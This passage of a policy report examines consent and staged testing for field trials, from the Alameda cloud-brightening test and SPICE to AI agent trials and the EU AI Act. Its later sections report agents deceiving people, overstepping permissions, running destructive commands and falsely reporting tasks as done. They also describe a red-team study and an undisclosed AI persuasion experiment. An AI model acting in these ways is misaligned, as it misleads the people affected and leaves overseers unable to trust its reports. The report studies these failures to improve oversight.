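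These are good reasons not to treat social license as a certificate. They are weaker reasons not to use it as a set of questions about who heard of a trial, when, and what happened to their objections, because anyone can check the answers. Even if the boundary is uncertain, leaving out people who are clearly inside it isn't justified. A reviewer can test for manufactured assent by asking whether a "no" could have stopped or changed the trial, and can count the meeting as publicity if it couldn't.

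### The Alameda experiment

The University of Washington's Marine Cloud Brightening Program wanted to test a machine, much like a snowmaker, that turns salt water into a fine mist. The team put it on the flight deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. Sensors would measure how the particles spread between 10 and 200 meters from the nozzles. The researchers told CBS News that they had not designed the test to alter clouds or the local weather.

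Before the trial, Farallon Strategies, consultants working for the university, concluded in *Assessment of Approval Processes for Small-Scale Atmospheric Sea Salt Process Studies* (2024) that it needed no new permits. The spray would stay below 100 tons a year, the threshold for a federal air permit, and the museum's existing permits would cover most of the rest. The only filing was a weather-modification report to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. Nobody had asked the city, the museum's landlord, whether it approved. Farallon Strategies relied instead on a letter in which the museum gave its own reading of its lease.

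Other people had known for months. The table draws on the consultants' assessment, the city's notices, and news reports. The main news report, *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025), is based on more than 400 internal documents.

| Who | When they knew of the Alameda test |
|---|---|
| Museum managers | By about August 2023 |
| Some donors, and scientists at NOAA and the Department of Energy | By about December 2023 |
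| NOAA's weather-modification office | March 22, 2024 |
| The *New York Times* and a local newspaper | Before the public launch on April 2 |
| The City of Alameda | Early April, from the news |

By then, the sprayer had run on three days in March. Sarah Doherty, the program's director, later told the council that it ran on six days in all, for less than three minutes at a time. The total was about 20 minutes. According to a USC account, the team had planned three sprays a day, four days a week, for 20 weeks.

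The secrecy was partly deliberate. Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere* cites a *Times* report that the organizers withheld the details because they feared critics would try to stop them. They had planned to let museum visitors watch and ask questions, but this openness would begin only once the machine was running.

The City of Alameda ordered a halt because, according to its *City responds to questions* (2024), the spraying violated the museum's lease. The museum's director told the local press she had believed the lease covered it. The city then hired consultants to check the spray for hazards to people, animals and the bay. They found no "measurable health risk" to the surrounding community and no risk to wildlife, according to a *New York Times* story carried by the Las Vegas Sun (2024). The city manager's report recommended that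 the council consider letting the tests resume with air monitors, limited hours and written confirmation from the regional air and water regulators.

The council considered the matter on June 4 and voted five to none after midnight to refuse. *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (City of Alameda, 2024) lists the council's concerns. Nobody had notified the city or the public before the project began, and the researchers had not approached the regional regulators. Councilmembers also wanted more analysis of the health effects and disliked having the tests so close to the public, particularly young people.

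The health concerns are hard to reconcile with the city's own review. Remarks in Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* suggest that how the team launched the experiment mattered more. Councilmember Malia Vella objected that even hearing the request meant "rewarding the fact that there was no disclosure." Doherty said that the team had wrongly assumed that the museum's arrangement with the city covered the work. Mayor Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft wanted to understand the technology more broadly, including "where it's leading to."

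Internal documents gave part of an answer a year later. A research plan from 2023 described a later test over 3,900 square miles of ocean, about 1.6 million times the area of the flight deck, off the west coast of North America, Chile or south-central Africa. The plan predicted changes in clouds "readily detectable from space" and made the ocean test conditional on success in Alameda. Hiar also found a text message that an unnamed team member had sent before a meeting with the museum's managers: "I'd avoid scaring them overly." After the halt, someone suggested paying the museum to stay closed during tests, and a colleague pointed out that the community might find this even worse.

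In SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025), Doherty conceded that the team had taken "too cautious an approach" to sharing information, but she denied that it was working toward the ocean experiment. She wrote that the descriptions were theoretical, drew on published papers, and had nothing to do with the meetings that the reporting had linked to them. Similar ideas had appeared in the scientific literature, and Daniele Visioni of Cornell University thought even the larger test was unlikely to alter weather patterns. However, the plan was part of a funding request and put the cost of the Alameda and ocean experiments at $10–20 million, so "theoretical" understates how serious it was. The council was entitled to know about the plan when deciding whether to host the first step.

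It is less clear that the city would have said yes if it had been told earlier. David Keith said in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* that the Alameda team may have been so closed because it had watched what happened to SCoPEx, his own project, which he thinks was "too open" with journalists. SCoPEx ended anyway, after the Saami Council and others objected. Keith has also argued that nobody would research controversial subjects if they all needed large-scale consensus first. He is right about that, but asking the owner of the pier is a much smaller requirement than large-scale consensus.

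The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* treats Alameda as a failure of disclosure rather than a rejection of the concept, and argues that affected communities should be able to give feedback and perhaps even veto a trial. The council's stated reasons mostly fit that reading, but the mayor's question about where the work was heading doesn't, because no amount of advance notice would have settled it.

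### Who objects to small experiments, and why

*Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022), a study of such disputes, had already covered the Washington program while it was stalled for lack of money. The researchers screened 44 planned or completed climate experiments and compared 21 in depth. Ten involved enhanced weathering, in which crushed rock absorbs carbon dioxide as it breaks down. Four involved ocean fertilization, three cloud brightening, three stratospheric injection and one the protection of ice. For each, the researchers looked at who planned the experiment, which risks the planners considered, who objected and how, and whether the planners changed anything in response. They chose many of the cases for being controversial, so the sample can't show how often experiments meet opposition.

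A small network of environmental groups, including the ETC Group and the Center for International Environmental Law, has led much of the opposition to solar geoengineering field trials, using arguments that transfer easily from one experiment to the next. They argue that the experiment starts a slide toward large-scale use, that it may do local harm, that nobody consented to it, and that it breaches international guidelines. The groups then press the host country's government, which has a reputation to protect. Planners tend to reply that the experiment is tiny and that a university has reviewed it, which answers only the objection about local harm.

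Some experiments drew little opposition because few people recognized them as geoengineering. E-PEACE, the 2011 release of smoke from a ship, met no organized opposition. Most of the weathering trials were presented as help for farmers or mines, and one mining company wanted carbon-neutral nickel partly to keep its social license. Low and colleagues call this kind of presentation "camouflage," but admit that it is hard to tell a disguise from an accurate description. Either way, a lack of objections is poor evidence of acceptance, because people can't object to a trial they haven't noticed.

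The Great Barrier Reef project also avoided the geoengineering label, but its organizers complied with national environmental law and obtained the consent of the area's Indigenous custodian. Campaigners later objected but did not stop the work.

The hardest case in the study is an ocean fertilization project off western Canada in 2012. A Haida community, worried about falling salmon numbers, borrowed 2.5 million Canadian dollars to release nutrients that would feed plankton and, it hoped, the salmon. Villagers voted for the loan, and their council approved the research permits. Low and colleagues consider this arguably the most thorough local engagement in their sample. The release took place about 400 km offshore, in international waters. When campaigners told the press, other scientists denounced the project as rogue science, and the news surprised Haida authorities. The company behind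 the project dissolved after the Haida removed Russ George, the entrepreneur who had helped persuade the village.

George had also told the villagers, incorrectly, that they could recover the money by selling carbon credits. The consent was local and formal, but it rested on a false promise and covered a stretch of ocean that was not the village's to offer. Low and colleagues ask, "Whose consent is relevant?" They don't answer this, but they advise planners to engage local people first and to take advice from scientific and campaign networks beyond the area. The Alameda team began spraying two years after their paper.

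### What the wider public thinks

If opposition comes mainly from a small network, the wider public might object less. The best recent evidence from the UK is a dialogue that the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), a public research funder, commissioned from the firm Hopkins Van Mil. In autumn 2025, 52 people from five parts of the country, broadly reflective of the population, spent more than 17 hours hearing from 19 specialists and discussing solar geoengineering in small groups.

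Most had never heard of SRM and at first found it rather like science fiction. By the end, according to Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification: a public dialogue* (2026), many strongly supported research, especially computer modeling, provided that it followed ethical principles. The participants drew up six of these:

- Do no harm to people or the environment.
- Do not distract from cutting emissions.
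- Work globally and fairly, under international oversight.
- Inform the public and involve it in decisions.
- Put the public good and future generations first.
- Be transparent, honest and accountable.

They disagreed about a possible seventh, a ban on research for private profit. Some wanted to keep companies out altogether, while others thought this unrealistic and preferred strong regulation.

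Support fell as the research moved outdoors. Some participants explicitly backed small, carefully controlled experiments, but there was little support for large ones, and many wanted a system of global governance before anyone considered field trials. Hopkins Van Mil acknowledges that the dialogue did not explore outdoor experiments in depth, and recommends a separate dialogue on their types and scales. The main examples participants discussed were four NERC-funded modeling projects. Their answers are useful guidance for a funder, but ARIA can't infer from them whether the people near one of its proposed sites will accept an experiment there.

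Surveys reach far more people but require much less from each participant. A survey of more than 30,000 people in 30 countries, led by Chad Baum of Aarhus University, found greater support for climate-intervention technologies in the Global South than in the Global North. In SRM360's *UK Public Dialogue Finds Support for SRM Research, With Reservations*, Baum says that the United States, the UK and Germany have dominated research on public opinion about SRM. A 2021 Pew survey found that 75% of US adults were somewhat or very concerned about using solar geoengineering, though only a minority knew much about it.

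Neither result is about a small trial, and people may view a trial differently from the technology. Someone who fears the technology may still want scientists to test a nozzle, and someone who likes it may not want the nozzle upwind of a school. A national average also combines the views of the few people near the site with those of millions who will never go there.

### Undisclosed AI comments on a Reddit forum

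A 2025 dispute over an AI experiment raised many of the same issues. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI-written arguments could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over roughly four months from November 2024, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, and the users did not know they were in an experiment.

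Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the test, the researchers used a second model to guess details such as age, gender and political leanings from a user's past posts, so that the reply could be tailored to that user. They said they had checked each comment before posting it, so the system was barely an agent in this report's sense. But it was an open-world trial on people who had not agreed to take part.

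A university ethics committee had considered the project before it began. The university said the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The forum's moderators later complained that the team had switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again.

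The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after the comments had been posted, and the moderators told the users in April. Many users were furious. The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first defended the value of the results and called the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before a study begins.

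In the draft results, AI comments changed minds several times as often as human ones. The researchers could fairly argue that people behave differently when they know which comments come from a machine. But this community was unusually easy to ask, because it had moderators, written rules and an inbox. The team could have proposed a notice that some comments over the next few months might come from an AI, with a way for users to opt out. That would have weakened the test somewhat, and the moderators might have refused. The team could also have run the test without involving any users, as OpenAI had already done by measuring its models' persuasiveness on copies of old posts from the same forum.

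The defense that the risks were minimal resembles the argument for the Alameda sprayer but is weaker. Researchers can measure salt in the air and compare it with a threshold, but someone who confided in an invented rape survivor was wronged even if no instrument can detect it.

### Apple's reviewers

The iPhone app trial described earlier was much milder. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, following a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw often tell the company before they announce it. Such a warning gives the company time to prepare but no say over the trial, because the trial has already ended.

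The people affected included Apple's reviewers, other developers waiting for a review, and anyone who downloaded the app, which worked well except for a sound switch that did nothing. The team did respect some limits by keeping its practice runs out of Apple's submission system and having a person approve the final release, as Apple's rules require. Reviewing one ordinary-looking app was a small imposition on Apple, which reviews apps routinely. The invented phone number was worse because reviewers might have relied on it.

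To ask first, the team would have had to find someone at Apple with the authority to agree, ideally someone who could keep the news from the reviewers. Companies make similar arrangements when they hire security testers to try to break in without warning the staff. But Apple might have refused or taken months to answer, and giving a company a veto over research into its own weaknesses has an obvious drawback. Telling Apple afterwards seems defensible for one harmless app, but it would not be for a thousand, because the trial would then create the spam the team was worried about.

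Apple also can't speak for everyone affected. It can speak for its reviewers and set the terms of its store, but developers whose updates wait longer in the queue have their own interests.

### The AI Village's recruits and strangers

In its review of 2025, the AI Village team describes giving 19 models 16 open-ended goals over nine months. The team reports that the agents raised $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, and recruited 39 people for an experiment the agents had designed. The experiment had no control condition, so it could not have shown much.

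Those 39 people were in a better position than the Reddit users because they could say no. But agreement counts for little if the invitation is misleading, and the team had to step in to stop the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. Asking this group properly would have required a person to check the invitation before it went out.

The email recipients had no such choice. While working on poverty reduction and promoting a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the other addresses did not exist. Later, when the team asked for acts of kindness, the agents sent unsolicited thank-you notes, which some recipients considered spam. The team has since told the agents not to message people who haven't asked for it.

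The team could not have asked these recipients for permission in advance, because it did not know whom the agents would choose, and an email asking for permission would itself have been unsolicited. Live sessions and public logs made the project very open, which helps viewers but not a charity worker who has never heard of the AI Village and receives a false claim about a partnership. The team could have limited the agents from the start to addresses whose owners had opted in. That would have made the trial less realistic, but it would have prevented most of the problem.

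### Three questions for a reviewer

Even without a theory of community, a reviewer can do better than these trials did by asking which bystanders the team can identify, which of those can refuse, and who can speak for the rest.

| Trial | Identifiable bystanders | Could they refuse? | Who could speak for others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda sprayer | Museum visitors and neighbors | Visitors could stay away; neighbors could not | City council and regional regulators |
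| Zurich comments | Forum users | No, because they did not know | The forum's moderators |
| App Store submission | Apple's reviewers | They could reject the app, but did not know it was a test | Apple, in part |
| AI Village experiment | The 39 recruits | Yes, if the invitation was accurate | Not needed for the recruits |
| AI Village emails | Nobody until the agents chose addresses | Not before the first message | Nobody obvious |

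If the team can identify the people a trial will affect, and those people can refuse, it should tell them the truth about the trial and ask for their consent. If asking would spoil the result, the team can ask a representative to approve an unannounced test, then tell the people affected soon afterwards. The representative must be able to refuse without penalty. If the team can't ask the people affected and nobody can speak for them, it should shrink the trial until one or the other is possible, for instance by restricting whom an agent may contact. A trial that still reaches unknown people needs much stronger evidence that it cannot hurt them.

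The reviewer should also ask what each representative has the authority to accept, and for whom. Alameda's council could decide about its own pier, but it could not accept brighter clouds on behalf of people in Chile. Likewise, a Haida village could not accept ocean fertilization for everyone who uses the Pacific, and Apple can let an agent into its own store but not into anyone else's. Every representative should also hear about any planned follow-up before agreeing to the first trial.

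No reviewer can ask everyone who might one day live with the finished technology. Public opinion has a proper role in guiding legislatures and public funders on what to pay for, how fast to go and which uses to forbid, but it can't substitute for asking the people a particular trial affects. If most of a country thinks AI is developing too fast, its lawmakers have reason to look at the pace, but that doesn't justify stopping an agent trial in which every participant is a willing adult. Likewise, the users of r/changemyview would have had the same right to be asked even if most of the country had been delighted with AI.

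## Staged testing: starting small and deciding when to go further

Alameda's mayor wanted to know where the spraying was leading. A staged program answers part of that question in advance. The team divides the work into steps of increasing size and puts a stage gate before each new step, a decision point where the project must meet set criteria to proceed. Companies have long used stage gates in product development to drop weak projects before they become expensive.

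A gate between stages does little unless somebody writes the criteria for passing it before the results arrive and somebody outside the team can stop the next stage. A team that has just finished one stage can nearly always find a reason to start the next. In the earlier example of a government that might ignore a bad result, a working gate would lower q, the probability that people go ahead anyway.

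### What "small" can mean

Hardly anyone objects to starting small, partly because "small" can mean several things. It can mean that a test releases little into the world, such as a few kilograms of particles or a few dozen emails. It can mean that the test affects people and the environment only slightly or briefly. It can also mean that the test brings full-scale deployment little closer.

A trial can be small in one of these ways and large in another. An agent that publishes a single malicious file makes a small release with potentially large consequences. The 1,000 kg release imagined by O'Loughlin and Visioni would have a small consequence but could be a large step toward use. This kind of mismatch caused trouble for the first stage gate in solar geoengineering.

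### SPICE and its two bathtubs of water

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a project of several UK universities and the company Marshall Aerospace. It began with a 2010 workshop organized by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, which then provided most of a £1.6 million grant. Most of the work was modeling and laboratory research on which particles might suit the stratosphere. The outdoor part would test the pump and hose. A helium balloon would hold up a 1 km hose, and a pump would push about 150 liters of water to the top, where it would spray out over a deserted field.

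According to The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate change project*, the engineers mainly wanted to see how wind moved a tethered balloon while they pumped about 100 kg of water an hour. They planned to use the data to model a full-scale balloon at 20 km, high enough to deliver particles to the stratosphere.

EPSRC put a stage gate in front of the test. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, who worked on the process, describe it in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). The team had to satisfy a panel on five criteria:

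- The team had identified the risks, was managing them, and could show that they were acceptable.
- The test complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team had a plan for explaining clearly what the project was and what it was for.
- The team had described possible future applications and their impacts, and had a way to keep these under review.
- The team had a way to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

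When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied about safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other criteria. In September, shortly before the planned launch, EPSRC postponed the test while the team did that work. Environmental groups were by then campaigning against the test. The team called it off in May 2012.

The people involved gave different reasons. Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, who led SPICE, published a personal statement that is reproduced in a mailing-list reply by the engineer Stephen Salter (2012). Watson found it hard to imagine a more benign experiment, but with no international rules in place, even a 1/20 scale model of the delivery system felt "somewhat premature." Many colleagues disagreed, arguing that aircraft could already carry sulfur dioxide to the stratosphere, so the balloon would not add a new capability.

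Watson's other concern was a patent application for equipment to disperse particles from a balloon. Peter Davidson, a consultant, had filed it with two Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne, before anyone proposed SPICE. Davidson had also been a mentor at the workshop that produced SPICE, where mentors helped judge which projects deserved funding. Most of the team learned the details of the application only about a year into the project. Cressey reported in *Canceled* that there was no suggestion of improper conduct. Davidson had left the room when SPICE was discussed, and he said that EPSRC knew about possible intellectual property. Hunt expected no revenue and promised to give any he received to climate charities. But another mentor was unhappy not to have heard about the application.

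Hunt gave a simpler explanation for the cancellation in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*. He said that EPSRC had still not approved the trial at the gate and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting." This is more consistent with Watson's statement than it seems, because the balloon data were meant for models that the project would build during its few years of funding, and each month of delay made the data less useful. Watson wrote that any further postponement would amount to cancellation.

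The gate's criteria rightly covered more than safety. On the physical criteria alone, SPICE would have passed in June 2011, and the argument about the hose's purpose would have started after the launch. Salter inadvertently showed why the physical criteria were not enough. He pointed out that the team could have pumped the water up without spraying it and still learned plenty about balloons and hoses. That test would have released nothing, yet it would have been just as large a step toward a delivery system.

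The timing was worse, because EPSRC applied the gate after it had awarded the grant and the team had designed the test, and the team had no firm date for a decision. The conflict of interest also needed to be addressed before the workshop, when disclosing it would have caused little trouble. If a funder can delay a decision indefinitely, it can end a project without ever deciding to, and nobody learns which criterion the project failed.

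### ARIA's five phases

ARIA, whose program includes five outdoor experiments, has put its review earlier. ARIA takes each experiment through five phases:

1. Technical design and site search. The team works out what it needs, looks at possible sites and contacts landowners and local authorities. Nobody commits to a site.
2. Engagement and impact assessment. The team meets residents in person and designs the experiment with them. Independent assessors examine its environmental effects and legality, and the team publishes the findings so that residents can respond.
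3. Scrutiny. ARIA's leadership decides, after a recommendation from an independent Oversight Committee, and publishes the decision with the recommendation.
4. The experiment. The team monitors the environment and stops if it observes an unexpected impact.
5. Conclusion. The team reports back to the community and publishes its data.

ARIA's phases are stages of a single experiment, so moving from phase 2 to phase 3 doesn't make the experiment bigger. ARIA puts an experiment on hold in the second phase if engagement is inadequate or local support is insufficient, so a community can stop a trial before the team has bought most of the equipment. Alameda's council, by contrast, got the chance to refuse after the sprayer was already running.

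The process is slow. In April 2026, about a year after announcing the funding, ARIA reported that three of the five experiments were still in the first phase. The other two continue earlier work on Arctic sea ice and the Great Barrier Reef.

ARIA also sets technical limits that apply before anyone discusses an experiment's merits. The experiment must be limited in size, release nothing toxic, and have effects that either dissipate within 24 hours or are fully reversible. The table shows how that last rule applies to the planned experiments.

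| Experiment | Size | How long the effects last |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice | 0.1 km² at first; 0.5–1 km² later if communities are supportive | Longer than a day, so the thicker ice has to count as reversible |
| Charged fog | One patch of fog | Up to a few minutes |
| Cloud brightening, UK | Bursts of spray lasting 5–10 minutes | Less than 24 hours |
| Cloud brightening, Great Barrier Reef | Similar approach to the UK test | Less than 24 hours |
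| Minerals in the stratosphere | Milligrams, exposed for hours to weeks | None, since the samples stay in a container and come back |

The rule excludes any real test of stratospheric injection, because particles released in the stratosphere stay up far longer than a day and nobody can collect them. Even SATAN's tiny release would have broken it. This explains why ARIA's mineral project retrieves its dust. Rules like this prevent some research, but they are easy to check, since an outsider can find out whether a plume has gone within a day much more easily than whether a release was "negligible."

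The size limit needs to be just as precise. ARIA has described the patch of fog as the size of a tennis court and, elsewhere, as the size of a football field, which is more than 20 times as large. A patch of either size is probably harmless, but a community's consent to the smaller one doesn't cover the larger.

The 24-hour rule does not address whether an experiment brings deployment closer. ARIA says it does not fund research to facilitate deployment, but the mineral project will help determine whether limestone or corundum deserves further study as a material for stratospheric injection. A good result would bring that technology slightly closer to use, even though nothing leaves the container. ARIA leaves this question to the third phase, when reviewers consider the broader effects on society.

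Another gap is that ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance*, a 2025 version of its rules, allows a single funding decision for a "series of linked experiments." This is convenient when the experiments are nearly identical, but if each one is larger than the last, it removes the decision points between them. ARIA's plan for the UK spray test handles this better, since the team may look for effects on clouds only if the short bursts prove successful and safe.

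### Two ways to sort larger experiments

ARIA's limits allow only small experiments, so they don't cover the larger ones that Redmond Roche and colleagues place in their intermediate and distant phases. Of their 14 types of experiment, six are for stratospheric injection, five for cloud brightening and three for thinning high clouds or clouds of mixed ice and water. An experiment's phase depends partly on legal thresholds, which they examine mainly for the EU. The same release could move from the near phase to the intermediate phase if a parliament changed a threshold.

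Doherty, Diamond and colleagues instead sort experiments by physical scale, and only for marine cloud brightening. Their framework has six stages, with a gate between consecutive stages. The table follows SilverLining's *A Framework for Sunlight Reflection Field Research* (2026), a summary from an organization that supports such research.

| Stage | What the researchers do | Scale |
|---|---|---|
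| I | Track salt particles as they leave the sprayer | A few hundred meters |
| II | Follow the plume as it spreads toward the clouds | A few kilometers |
| III | Brighten a cloud with one intermittent plume | One track lasting a few hours |
| IV | Run several plumes at once to see how they interact | Several tracks |
| V | Keep one track going in varied weather | Weeks or months |
| VI | Run several plumes across a region | About 100 km by 100 km |

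Before each new stage, reviewers would weigh what the smaller study found against the physical and social risks of the next one. They can compare the experiment with ship exhaust and volcanoes to judge its scale. Even Stage VI should stay below the level at which it would measurably change regional temperature or weather, and the researchers argue that a detectable temperature change would take spraying over vast areas for far longer. Barros (2026), an editor at the journal that published the paper, highlights its provision for monitoring such side effects. Monitoring matters because the limit on Stage VI is based partly on the same cloud models that the experiments are supposed to correct.

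The Alameda test fits Stage I, and the ocean test in the team's internal plan was almost exactly the size of a Stage VI test. The closest thing to a gate in the plan was that the ocean test depended on success in Alameda. Doherty has now helped write a framework that would put four stages and five gates between the two tests.

A team can pass every gate in a ladder like this without ever considering whether to give up, because at each gate it only judges whether the last stage went well enough to continue. Diamond and Feingold (2022) had proposed a remedy, with six scientific checkpoints that cloud brightening must pass to be viable. Each has an "exit ramp" that would end the research program. With an exit ramp, everyone knows beforehand that the research will stop if the clouds fail to brighten, even if the sprayer works perfectly and harms nobody.

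Researchers can also plan backward from the decision their work is meant to inform. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, introduces a roadmap of 45 research activities for stratospheric injection that starts from the decision about whether anyone could ever use it responsibly. This should expose studies that could not affect the decision. It also makes every remaining study a visible step toward that decision, which will not reassure people who think nobody should be preparing to make it.

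### What to limit when the trial is an agent

Kilograms and hours measure a sea-salt plume reasonably well, but a cap on the number of runs doesn't contain an AI agent. Each stage of an agent trial therefore needs several limits at once, and each gate should specify which of them to relax in the next stage. The table gives an example for an agent that writes to businesses.

| Limit | A possible first stage |
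|---|---|
| People contacted | 60 businesses that have agreed to hear from it |
| Money spent | $200 in total, on a card that declines anything more |
| Permissions held | May send email; may not sign contracts, install software or open accounts |
| Duration | Two weeks, after which the accounts close automatically |
| What people can undo | Every order is cancellable, and each message waits an hour before it leaves |
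| Who can stop the run | A named person on duty who can cut the agent's access within minutes |

The hour's wait is a modest version of ARIA's rule on reversibility. A person can delete an email while it is still in a queue, but can't take it back once someone has read it. Most of an agent's actions become permanent at some point, such as payment, publication or delivery, and a team can often put a delay or a human check just before that point.

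The limits also have to hold whether or not the agent cooperates. For example, a bank card that declines charges over the spending limit is more reliable than an instruction to be thrifty, because agents have ignored firmer instructions than that.

### Project Vend grows without a published gate

Anthropic's Project Vend is a useful test case because it ran in phases. In the first, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the company and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its emails appeared to go to wholesalers but reached only Andon Labs, whose staff also did the physical work.

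The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. For about a day around April 1, it also claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blazer and tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business.

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the companies switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. They gave the agent better tools for research and tracking costs, added a second agent as its chief executive, and opened shops in New York and London. Results improved a good deal, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedure, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. But the agent was ready to sign a contract for future onions until a staff member pointed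 out that US law forbids it, and it offered someone a security job below California's minimum wage. In a related test in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock and buy a PlayStation, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

The first phase scores well on most of the limits. The customers were colleagues who knew they were dealing with an AI, the shop could not lose much, and the fake email tool kept the agent away from strangers. The move to the second phase is harder to assess, because Anthropic published no criteria that the first phase had to meet, and the agent had failed commercially. The companies then changed the model, the tools and the number of sites at roughly the same time. This is a good way to develop a product but a weak staged test, because the first month provided little evidence of how the new arrangement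 would behave in three cities.

None of this did much harm, and a formal review of a snack shop would have been excessive. But the onion and wage episodes involved legal commitments, which the first phase had hardly tested. At a gate, someone would have asked whether the agent could now make binding promises, and requiring a person to approve any contract or job offer would have been enough.

### Two weeks with few restrictions

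*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial in which AI agents had broad permissions. The researchers set up the agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Of the six agents they name, four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a private chat server. The agents could use the command line without restriction and rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

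They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands, used computing resources without limit and spread unsafe practices to one another. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep something secret and then to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation it reset its whole email setup and lost access to its mail.

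Virtual machines kept most of the damage from reaching outsiders, and the participants had volunteered. The weakest limit was on whom the agents could contact. The agents had to send greetings to lab members knowing only their names. The researchers stepped in when an agent could not find the right address, but an agent guessing at addresses could still write to a stranger.

| Limit | Vend, first phase | Vend, second phase | Agents of Chaos |
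|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | Staff at one office | Staff at offices in three cities | 20 researchers and other lab members |
| Money | About $1,000 to start | No figure | No figure |
| Permissions | Prices, stock, chat | Wider research and business tools | Command line, email, own instructions |
| Duration | About a month | Several months | Two weeks |
| Undoing mistakes | Refunds; small losses | Refunds; staff caught an illegal contract | Some files and settings lost |
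| Who could stop it | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Each agent's owner |

Shapira and colleagues invited people to attack a system that they had deliberately left open, against OpenClaw's own security advice. They were not trying to estimate how often agents fail, and their results can't be used to estimate the breach rate in a well-run deployment. They point out that one counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, while demonstrating robustness takes a lot of positive evidence. Their study could therefore justify a decision not to move to the next stage of testing, but no number of days without a breach in the same setup could have justified going much further.

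They found that in several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. A team that counts failures by reading its agents' own summaries will miss some, so gate criteria have to rely on bank records, server logs and accounts from the people affected by the agents' actions.

### The EU's rules for testing in real-world conditions

The EU's AI Act contains the closest thing to a legal gate for agent trials. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from that exemption, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Real-world testing means trying out a system temporarily, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation.

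Articles 60 and 61 set the conditions for testing high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a test environment that an authority supervises:

- The provider writes a plan covering the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the national market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may go ahead, except where national law rules out approval by silence.
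- Participants give informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time without a reason. A narrow exception covers law enforcement.
- The test lasts no longer than it needs to and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- People must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
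- Qualified staff oversee the test. After a serious incident the provider must fix the problem at once, suspend the test until it has done so, or end it.

Under the 30-day rule, silence from the authority counts as approval, whereas SPICE could not go ahead without its funder's approval. The rule protects providers from indefinite delay, but an overworked authority may approve tests by default when nobody there has read the plans.

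The rules' main limitation is their coverage. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* notes that only systems listed in Annex III of the Act originally qualified for testing outside sandboxes. That list of sensitive uses includes hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, exam grading, border control, and influencing how people vote. Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 extend such testing beyond the list, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The European Commission had proposed adding AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

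The list therefore covers an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that runs a shop, submits an app to Apple or writes to charities, however many people it bothers. It would cover a persuasion experiment like the one on r/changemyview only if the system was meant to sway votes. The list sorts systems by their intended purpose, but nobody intended the agents that broke into companies in 2026 to do so.

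The amendments also changed the dates. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that technical standards and national authorities were running late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Real-world testing rules, including the wider coverage; the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI |
| December 2, 2027 | Main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
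| August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

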